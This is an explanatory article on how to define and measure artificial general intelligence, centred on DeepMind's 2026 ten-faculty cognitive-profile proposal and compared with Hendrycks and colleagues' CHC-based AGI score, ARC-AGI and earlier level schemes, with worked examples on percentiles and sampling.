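# DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework for AGI and its rivals

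## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of things people can do with their minds. Unlike a chess program, which does one thing well, an AGI would also have to draft a contract, follow a film, calm an angry customer and pick up a card game it had never seen. Beyond that rough idea, researchers, companies and forecasters use the term for quite different things. In March 2026, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a way to make it testable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten mental abilities and placing each result on the range of scores that people get. Several rival proposals differ over what AGI is as well as how to test for it.

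### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could learn, use general knowledge, and work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell and colleagues quote this sentence but leave out "industrial or military", which makes it read more like a definition of general mental ability than it was. Gubrud was thinking about machines replacing people, and he added that they need not be conscious, or have any competence their job does not require, so long as they could take over tasks such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

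Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and the name caught on through a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful, broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" and 2005. The book's description of AGI systems included the ability to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were built.

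So the term had two meanings almost from the start. Gubrud's machine replaces human workers, and the machine in Goertzel and Pennachin's book learns things its makers never taught it. Both ideas still appear in the present dispute. Legg later co-founded DeepMind.

### Why the meaning matters now

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud partner, once depended on the definition of AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that dropped this condition. Payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) read as the end of the AGI clause.

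The term AGI still has commercial appeal. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this remark as a sign that the term had become marketing. Even if so, Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, credits the term with steering trillions of dollars in investment while its meaning shifted.

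Forecasters worry, more practically, that nobody can score a prediction about an undefined event. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three forecasts. The annual State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. LEAP, a panel of experts and practiced forecasters, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of specialists on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Its median forecast is 2050. The AI Futures Project avoids the term "AGI" and instead forecasts an "automated coder" that could take over the programming at an AI company. One of its leaders expects this in 2028. The 23-year gap between the first two forecasts might come from disagreement about the pace of AI or only from different meanings of "AGI", and nobody can tell which without a definition for the 2027 forecast.

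Lawmakers have so far worked without an official definition of AGI. Burnell and colleagues argue that the lack of a sound measure makes it hard for lawmakers to write good rules. After Brockman's claim, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that American review of new models before release is voluntary and that Europe has no pre-release check. So no official had to decide whether Brockman was right. If a law took effect at AGI, somebody would have to decide, and a court could do little with a definition of AGI as a "spiritual concept".

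### Definition, measure and threshold

Much of the argument about AGI confuses definitions, measures and thresholds, which are easier to tell apart in an ordinary case such as adulthood. We might define an adult as someone mature enough to run their own life. Age in years is an imperfect measure of that maturity, since some thirty-year-olds are less mature than some sixteen-year-olds. Eighteen is a threshold, which legislators chose and could have set elsewhere. Someone may accept the definition but reject the measure, or accept both but want the threshold at twenty-one.

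A definition of AGI states what would count as AGI, a measure shows how close a system is, and a threshold marks the point at which it qualifies. Few proposals supply all three. The ARC Prize organization, which runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle and game benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to learn anything people can learn to do, with no more experience than they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* repeats a warning from the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so the games measure progress but set no threshold. Burnell and colleagues focus almost entirely on the measure. They describe what it would mean for a system to outscore half the human sample on every ability, or 99 percent of it, but even at 99 percent they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions. The LEAP panel instead writes its thresholds into the definition. AGI Society's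 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who said in the same month that AGI had arrived, specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

People can agree on Astra's results on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In its best run Astra scored 99.9 percent, and on 96 percent of the levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize published these figures and called them a major milestone, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Brockman thought OpenAI had reached AGI. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but denied that it proved AGI, because he expected Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. A higher score would not settle the disagreement.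 By December a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with a special test setup, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The definitions themselves can differ even more, enough that two experts could read the same table of Astra's results without changing their minds. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could be applied to almost anything. On this view, generality is separate from level of skill, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field of AGI research, objected in the same article that a truly intelligent system should not need the whole Internet to learn.

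Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, goes further and argues that the continuing dispute shows AGI is not here, because the dispute would have stopped if a system had really crossed the line. That does not follow, because people who put the line in different places will keep disagreeing after a system has crossed some of the lines, and perhaps for some time after it has crossed all of them.

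### Some terms of measurement

The serious proposals all borrow from the study of human abilities, and a few ideas from that study recur throughout the debate.

A *percentile* gives a rank among people. A system at the 75th percentile did better than 75 of every 100 people who took the test. Percentiles are easy to understand, but they don't show how far apart the scores are. If nearly everyone recalls between 30 and 34 words from a list, one extra word can move a system past a quarter of the sample, while the same gain might barely change its rank on a test with widely spread scores. A system that beats everyone is at the top of the scale no matter how large its lead is.

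The people in the sample form the *human baseline*, and the choice of people can change whether a system passes. A system might read contracts better than nine adults in ten but worse than almost any lawyer. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up on the level, so the baseline is somewhat harder to match than the typical player's performance.

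*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a school tests arithmetic with long word problems in English. A pupil who is excellent at arithmetic but still learning English may fail, because the test also measures reading. Burnell and colleagues list poor construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in their own method, along with poorly made tasks and the fact that AI systems can give quite different answers to the same question on different tries.

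One way to identify which abilities to test is *factor analysis*, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying abilities behind the correlations among many test scores. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, reading, map reading and mentally rotating shapes. Those who do well on vocabulary usually do well on reading, and those who are good with maps are usually good with shapes, but the link between the verbal pair and the spatial pair is weaker. Two factors, one verbal and one spatial, would account for most of this pattern. The weaker link between the pairs suggests something common to all four tests, which psychologists call *g*, for general intelligence. Goertzel thought one advantage of the name AGI was that it recalls *g*. These correlations come from people, though, and a machine's strengths might cluster differently.

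*Item response theory* deals with the fact that questions differ in difficulty. It is a statistical model that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, on one scale. In the simplest version, a test taker of ability *a* has this chance of answering a question of difficulty *d* correctly:

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. One unit more ability raises it to about 73 percent, and one unit less lowers it to about 27 percent. Suppose two students each answer six out of ten questions correctly, one on an easy test and the other on a hard one. If the tests share enough questions to put them on a common scale, the model assigns a higher ability to the student who took the hard test. Burnell and colleagues suggest such a model as a sounder way to score each ability than adding up results.

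All of this fails if the test taker has seen the answers. An AI system can score well on a benchmark while knowing very little if the questions appeared in its training text, a problem called *contamination*. The usual remedy is a *held-out test*, whose questions the testers keep private. Burnell and colleagues ask for held-out tests throughout, and complain that many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public.

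A language model also needs software, called a *harness*, to feed it inputs, store its notes and carry out its actions. The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. At its maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, under which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 98.6 percent with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with gains from its harness to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

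*Jaggedness*, finally, means that a system is far better than people at some things and worse at others. AGI Society lists scores that OpenAI reported for Astra, including 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of automation tasks. The gap very likely reflects jaggedness, but the two percentages are not on the same scale, and 41.4 percent could be a good score if most people do badly on AutomationBench. Measuring how uneven Astra is would require human scores on both tests.

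### The positions and where they part

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would judge a system by its profile across ten abilities, each compared with the range of human scores. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) also use ten abilities, taken from the psychology of human testing, but combine them with equal weights into a single AGI score from 0 to 100 percent. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised ARC-AGI, judges a system by how efficiently it learns new skills. Others define AGI by the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

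These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether excellent mathematical ability can make up for a poor memory, or whether AGI requires a minimum on every ability. The second is whether tests made for people measure the same thing when a machine takes them. The third is whether tools and surrounding software are part of the system, which would make Astra's 98.6 percent its real score, or outside help, like a calculator brought into an exam.

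## DeepMind's ten abilities and how it would test them

DeepMind had tried once before to bring order to discussions of AGI. In *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated AI systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Apple's assistant Siri and the chess computer Deep Blue are both rated as narrow systems, but Deep Blue ranks two levels higher on performance. Most of the performance levels are defined by percentiles.

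| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | no AI involved | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the grammar checker Grammarly | none |
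| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays Go | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

"Skilled" here means having the skill in question, so a system's English prose would be compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues thought ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple programming in September 2023, but not at most other tasks, so they rated it Level 1 as a general system. They considered Level 2, "Competent AGI", the closest match to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

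But nobody could check these ratings, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count toward generality, whether any of them are compulsory, and how many a system has to pass. They hesitated to adopt even a simple rule such as 90 percent of the tasks, though they expected the right figure to be very high. They wanted a benchmark that testers would keep adding to, but did not propose one.

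The 2026 proposal is meant to supply the test. Burnell and twelve colleagues wrote it, three of whom (Shane Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe) had also worked on the levels. They dated their paper March 16, announced it on Google's blog the next day, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May. The main change is that they identify the mental abilities people use in tasks of any kind and propose to test those, instead of trying to say which tasks an AGI must perform.

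A good argument for this approach is that no list of tasks is ever complete, and a system that passes every task on the list may still fail the next one. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain the advantage with a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict the result at any bar height. A success rate of 85 percent, which is the kind of score most benchmarks give, lets us predict very little because we don't know how high the bars were.

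A second argument is that AI systems have uneven abilities. An employer interviewing an accountant does not check whether the accountant can count the people in a photograph. As Prunty and colleagues point out, we can take such basic abilities for granted in human candidates, but not in AI. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models questions that most people find easy, and 23 percent of the wrong answers came from miscounting objects. Some of these models come from the same families that have been producing new mathematics. A test that starts from the whole of human cognition might find such weaknesses, which a test of only difficult professional work would miss.

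Burnell and colleagues say that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including those of Hendrycks and Chollet, neither cover the full range of human cognition nor compare systems properly with people. They intend their list of ten abilities to cover that range and their testing protocol to provide a proper comparison.

### The eight basic faculties

Burnell and colleagues call each broad ability a *cognitive faculty*. They based the list on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and an appendix divides each faculty into smaller abilities. Eight of the ten faculties are basic building blocks.

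*Perception* is the ability to take in and process information from the environment. It ranges from detecting an edge or a color to following the events in a video. It also includes separating the voices of two people talking at once. Burnell and colleagues treat vision, hearing and text in detail. They mention touch, smell and temperature only briefly because it is unclear how much these matter for intelligent behavior, though they would be useful to a robot cook.

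*Generation* is the ability to produce outputs, such as text, speech, body movements or clicks on a screen. It covers carrying out an action, not choosing one. A system that means to press "Save" but hits "Delete" has a problem with generation, whereas wrongly deciding to press "Delete" is a failure of a different ability. Generation also includes motor control, which is a little surprising because Morris and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AGI need not be able to do physical tasks. The 2026 paper does not explain how much a system without a body should be marked down for lacking motor control.

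*Attention* is the ability to focus mental resources on part of a scene, a thought or a task. This is difficult because a system has to ignore distractions and still notice the unexpected. For example, a clerk copying figures should ignore the radio but notice a fire alarm. A good test would have to include both distractions and unexpected events.

*Learning* means acquiring new knowledge or skills, and *memory* means storing and retrieving information over time. Burnell and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in a test, but some failures clearly belong to one or the other. If you tell a system that a colleague has moved offices and it still gives the old room number immediately afterwards, it has failed to learn, whereas if it gives the new number on Monday but has lost it by Friday, it has failed to remember. The kinds of learning they list include learning from rewards and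 punishments, from practice and from watching somebody else. Many current systems learn only during training or within a single session, and Burnell and colleagues think these systems should also be able to keep what they learn afterwards.

Memory in the framework covers more than knowing facts. It includes *prospective memory*, the ability to remember a planned action at the right time, such as buying milk on reaching the store. An AI agent needs this if its user says at the start "ask me before you delete anything" and the first deletion comes up two hours later. Forgetting also counts as an ability, because a system that never discards outdated or wrong information will keep making mistakes based on it, and storage and retrieval become less efficient.

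*Reasoning* is the ability to draw valid conclusions. It includes deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion; induction, where repeated observations make a conclusion probable; and abduction, which is finding the best explanation for something, as a mechanic does when a car won't start. It also includes analogies and mathematical calculation.

*Metacognition* is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it. One part is *confidence calibration*, the ability to estimate accurately how likely one's answers are to be right. If a well-calibrated system assigns 80 percent confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them will be correct. Another part is judging where information came from, such as whether a figure in a summary was in the original document or is the system's own guess.

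*Executive functions* are the abilities that direct behavior toward a goal, such as planning, switching between tasks and holding back a habitual response. DeepMind includes working memory, the ability to manipulate information in the head, here rather than under memory. Kelly and colleagues found what looks like a failure to hold back a habit. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that the testers had changed. They don't describe this in terms of executive functions, and careless reading could also explain it.

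### Two faculties that combine the others

Burnell and colleagues call the remaining two faculties composite because they draw on several of the basic ones. *Problem solving* is the ability to find effective solutions to problems in particular domains. A person repairing a leaking tap has to see where the water comes from, recall how taps work, plan the repair and carry it out, and could fail at any of these steps. The examples in the appendix range from knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight to proposing new scientific hypotheses and experiments.

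*Social cognition* is the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately. It includes reading a tone of voice, understanding what another person believes or wants, cooperating, and negotiating. It also includes persuasion and deception, because the list is meant to record abilities that people have, so a system that can't mislead anyone would lose marks. Burnell and colleagues note that persuasion and deception could be harmful depending on the context. Morris and colleagues had already leaned toward testing dangerous abilities because most of them also have good uses, but warned that a public test might help bad actors improve them.

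Because of this structure, the ten results would not be independent. A system that plans badly will score low on executive functions and probably on problem solving too, so two low scores might well reflect a single weakness.

### Results, not mechanisms

The list covers what a system can do, not how it does it. Morris and colleagues took the same approach in 2023, when they argued that an AGI need not think in a humanlike way or be conscious. The approach is practical because AI designs change quickly, and a test that assumed a particular design would soon be useless. Psychologists, for example, distinguish short-term from long-term memory because human brains seem to have different mechanisms for them. An AI system may have neither mechanism or several, so Burnell and colleagues would measure how much information it keeps track of, for how long and how accurately.

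They don't always follow the principle. Their entry on reasoning says that automatic pattern matching would not normally count. But if two systems give the same correct answers, one by logic and the other by matching patterns, they differ only in how they reached them. A tester could try to tell them apart with unfamiliar problems, on which pattern matching ought to fail, and perhaps that is all the remark means. "Thought generation", listed under generation, is even harder to square with the principle, because Burnell and colleagues concede that thoughts are internal and may be impossible to evaluate.

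Burnell and colleagues include text perception, although no human faculty corresponds to it directly, because so much of society depends on written information and so much of what today's models can do comes from it. People take in writing through their eyes, or through their fingers with braille. A language model receives it as *tokens*, short chunks of text that software turns into lists of numbers, without the shapes of the letters. The conversion loses information, and Burnell and colleagues connect this loss with the trouble that models have with spelling and with small changes to a text. By their standard, an AGI should understand a text given to it in this form at least as well as a person who reads the same text on a page.

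### The three stages of testing

Under DeepMind's protocol, testers give the system a broad set of tasks covering every faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and work out where the system's results fall among the people's on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues place five requirements on the tasks:

- Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure reveals what is weak. If a memory question sits inside a long and cluttered document, a wrong answer might come from poor attention instead.
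- The test questions should ideally be private, to guard against contamination.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Without this, Google would be marking its own models.
- The tasks should vary in how difficult people find them, and should include some that are easy for people and hard for AI.
- The tasks for each faculty should vary in structure and format, for instance by mixing multiple-choice questions with open ones, and single questions with tasks of several steps.

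Kelly and colleagues found an example of why the last requirement matters. They wrote their questions in groups of four that required the same skill and differed only in details such as names, order or layout. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced only 11 in 324. A tester who wrote only one of the four would have concluded that current AI can or can't do this kind of spatial reasoning depending on which one they wrote.

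In the second stage, the people work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, examples (if any), answer format and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools. The sample of people should be large, and everyone in it needs an upper secondary education (in the United States, a high-school diploma), because many real situations call for knowledge that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually through formal education.

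This baseline differs from the one in the 2023 levels, and it is much lower for specialist knowledge such as medicine and law, which the new list puts under memory. A system at the 90th percentile for medical knowledge would know more than nine in ten people with medical skills on the earlier scale, but only more than nine in ten high-school graduates on the new one. Most of those graduates have never studied medicine, so the system might still be unsafe as a doctor. The two baselines are probably much closer for attention or planning, because nearly everyone has some skill at those.

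The third stage produces the *cognitive profile*, a chart with one position for each of the ten faculties and no overall score. To draw it, testers need a single score per faculty for every person and system, but Burnell and colleagues leave open how to calculate that score. Keeping the faculties separate prevents strength in one from hiding weakness in another, but an average can still hide weakness within a faculty. For example, a system might know more facts than any living person but be very bad at remembering planned actions, and averaging the two could put its memory at the 70th percentile.

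The paper describes three systems with different profiles. The first is below the human median on at least one faculty and would probably struggle in some real situations. The second is above the median on all ten and would probably do well in many real situations. The third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, so it matches almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. The paper is slightly inconsistent about this third profile. The text uses the 99th percentile, but the chart's caption describes the system as beating the best score in the human sample. A footnote describes the best score as a somewhat stronger standard and adds that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

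### An example with 200 people

Suppose testers give the same tasks to 200 adults and an AI system. The system outscores 180 of the adults on reasoning and 60 of them on learning.

- Reasoning: 180 / 200 = 90 percent, so the system is at the 90th percentile.
- Learning: 60 / 200 = 30 percent, so it is at the 30th percentile.

Even if the other eight results are excellent, this system has the first kind of profile because it has a score below the median. A different 200 people would have given slightly different figures. The usual margin of error is about four percentile points either way for the first result and about six for the second, so the sample is large enough to conclude that this system reasons better than most people and learns less well than most.

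A few hundred people are too few to support a claim about the 99th percentile. In a sample of 200, only about two people lie above that line, so the claim depends on how well those two happened to do. Suppose the system really belongs at the 98th percentile, meaning that two adults in every hundred would beat it. A sample of 200 should then contain about four such people, but by chance nearly one sample in four will contain two or fewer, and the testers will wrongly report that the system has reached the 99th percentile. With 2,000 people, the same mistake would happen less than once in a thousand samples. Burnell and colleagues ask for a "large sample" without giving a number. A few hundred people are enough to find a serious weakness, but a claim that a system matches almost anyone at everything needs thousands.

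Very few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be (1/2 to the tenth power). People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, so the real proportion is higher. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong, it would be only about one person in eleven, assuming bell-shaped scores. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, most people in the sample do too. A system above the median on all ten would be much more evenly capable than the typical person, and it is not obvious that AGI should require this.

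Sampling people is only one source of uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues also warn about faulty tests and inconsistent answers, and the inconsistency can be large. Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times, then estimated how often it would answer all four questions in a related group correctly four times each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent of questions right on a single try and 92.4 percent of groups right on the stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 percent to 63.0 percent. Some drop is inevitable because one wrong answer in sixteen fails the group, but the gap between the two models widened from under 7 points to 29. A profile built on single attempts could therefore make two systems look alike when one is much more dependable.

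### What the ten leave out

Burnell and colleagues name four things outside the ten faculties that matter for judging an AI system, including speed. A system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, and a self-driving car that identifies a hazard too late has effectively failed to identify it. But speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so they would record it alongside every faculty rather than treat it as one.

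They also leave out *propensities*, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A high score for deception would show that a system can mislead people, but not whether it ever does so without being asked. Its willingness to take risks and its agreement with human values are also propensities. These may be the most important facts about a system for safety, but the profile would include none of them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and call for separate tests.

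Creativity is a harder omission to accept, since Morris and colleagues had named it in 2023 as something an AGI benchmark should measure. It is hard to test because a creative work is supposed to be both new and good, and people disagree about what is good, especially when the work is unlike anything before it. The new list covers some of the ingredients of creativity, such as mental flexibility and general knowledge, but the profile would not show whether a system with all the ingredients could write a decent novel.

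Finally, a profile doesn't replace testing a system on the job it will do. A hospital that wants to use AI to triage patients still has to test it on triage. Burnell and colleagues see their tests as a way to explain failures and guide improvements, and they see trials in real workflows as the better guide to deployment and economic effects.

Burnell and colleagues "hypothesize", but have not proved, that the ten faculties capture what a general and capable system needs. They acknowledge that some features of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines have abilities people lack, such as seeing by laser or producing an image directly, which the present list doesn't properly cover. Most importantly, nobody has yet shown how a weakness in a given faculty affects performance in real work. A system that can't plan will presumably do badly at long tasks, but they accept that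 somebody still has to show this and measure the effect.

Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They added executive functions to this list when they announced a public contest to build new tests. Their paper does not score any real systems. Its three profiles are of invented systems, and the human scores behind them are also illustrative.

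### Since March 2026

As of early December 2026, DeepMind appears to have published neither scores on the ten faculties nor a revised list. The closest thing is *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November by DeepMind and other Google researchers, which shares three authors with the March paper, including Burnell. It reports results for real models and meets some of the protocol's requirements, because each question targets a single skill and about four-fifths of the 544 questions remain private.

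Kelly and colleagues designed the test to find out how often models fail at simple things, and the design is sensible for that purpose. It is not a cognitive profile, however, and they do not present it as one or cite the March paper. They sort the questions into 20 categories of their own, such as counting objects and reading charts. Four people answered one question from each group, and the group stayed in the test only if at least three of them answered correctly. Four people are too few to provide a percentile, and a larger sample's scores would not vary much either, because people find the questions easy.

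Researchers outside DeepMind have come closer to drawing actual profiles. Prunty and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, cite the DeepMind proposal and profile six AI systems on 18 capabilities they chose themselves. Two of them, Lucy Cheke and José Hernández-Orallo, had given Burnell and colleagues feedback on the March paper. They take questions from existing benchmarks and have a language model follow written guidelines to rate how much each question demands of each capability, from 0 to 5. They can then estimate the level of demand at which a given system starts to fail. They found that the systems differed more across capabilities than across model families, which means that today's leading systems tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, whichever company made them.

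Prunty and colleagues chose the levels in these profiles with a rough idea of how many adults would reach each one, but they did not test a sample of adults, as DeepMind's protocol requires. They also do not supply the missing evidence about real work. They asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability is to their jobs, and combined the answers with the profiles to estimate which tasks would suit AI. This is a reasonable way to decide what to try first, but it assumes that the profile predicts performance on the job, and Prunty and colleagues say that the estimates do not replace a pilot.

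DeepMind has meanwhile continued to define AGI without the ten faculties. In *From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind report from June on what might come after AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system at the "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks". They equate this with "Competent AGI", the second of the 2023 levels, which is not quite right because Competent AGI meant the median of skilled adults, while they elsewhere put AGI at roughly the median of today's humans. They say they need only a rough starting point and that finer distinctions are outside the report's scope. For a more formal grounding, they use a theoretical measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the report's authors, devised in 2007. It defines intelligence as average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones.

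Suppose the invented system from the example above beats the median person on everything except learning, where it is at the 30th percentile. The word "most" in the June definition would let Genewein and colleagues call it an AGI, provided that its poor learning spoiled only a minority of tasks. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". Shane Legg, who gave AGI its name, co-wrote both papers.

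## The psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues

Five months before DeepMind published its ten faculties, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) listed ten abilities and scored two AI systems on them. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, on a scale where 100 percent means AGI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His 32 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped build the theory behind the list.

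Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning both breadth and depth of ability. The comparison is with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all of them, so an AGI need not have the expertise of both a surgeon and a patent lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and touch because they want to measure a system's mind rather than its limbs or sensors. They also leave out economic value, arguing that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

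### Where the ten abilities come from

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using the psychological literature on it. Hendrycks and colleagues do use it, taking their list of mental abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy that psychologists worked out from more than a century of test results.

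The theory takes its name from three psychologists. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell split general intelligence into the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and the ability to use what one has already learned. His student John Horn added other abilities, such as visual processing and speed. John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test scores and published a three-level hierarchy of abilities in 1993. McGrew later proposed combining it with the Cattell-Horn model.

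Factor analysis, which looks for a few abilities behind many correlations, produces a hierarchy when analysts apply it more than once. Suppose two vocabulary tests have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and so do two map-reading tests, but any vocabulary test and any map test have a correlation of only 0.32. We can explain this with two underlying abilities, one verbal and one spatial, if each test has a correlation of 0.8 with its own ability:

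- Two tests of the same ability: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- Two tests of different abilities: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The 0.5 in the second line is the correlation between the two abilities themselves. Dozens of tests can involve many such abilities, and analysts can look for a smaller number of factors that explain the correlations between them. In CHC theory, the lowest level consists of *narrow abilities*, such as memory span, the ability to repeat a short sequence. These belong to *broad abilities*, such as working memory capacity, and general intelligence is at the top. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow this scheme. Some psychologists criticize it, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to them without discussing their objections.

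Most of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* correspond closely to a broad ability in CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues merged general and specialist knowledge into one domain, and processing speed and reaction speed into another. They also added things that matter for AI in particular. For example, the CHC ability "retrieval fluency" covers how easily people bring things to mind, and the new version also tests whether a system makes things up. They list a CHC counterpart for most of the smaller abilities, but none for planning, the quality of a system's voice, or *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe or want.

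### Ten domains and a hundred points

Each domain is worth 10 points, and each point is one percent of the AGI score.

| Domain | How the points divide | A sample item |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history and culture, 2 each | Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread? |
| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | Count the letter "t" in "tennessee" |
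| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, 2 each | Find the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | A shopper picks up a can of moldy chips. Does she know about the mold? |
| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations 2 | Put a short list of mostly nonsense words in alphabetical order |
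| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | Repeat a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experiences |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | Find a path to the center of a maze |
| Auditory processing | speech recognition 4, voice 3, phonetics 1, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | Do "tref" and "gref" rhyme? |
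| Speed | ten abilities, 1 each | Say "hello" immediately after reading the instruction |

Testers decide which of these points a system has earned and add them up. This gives the same result as averaging the ten domains with equal weights.

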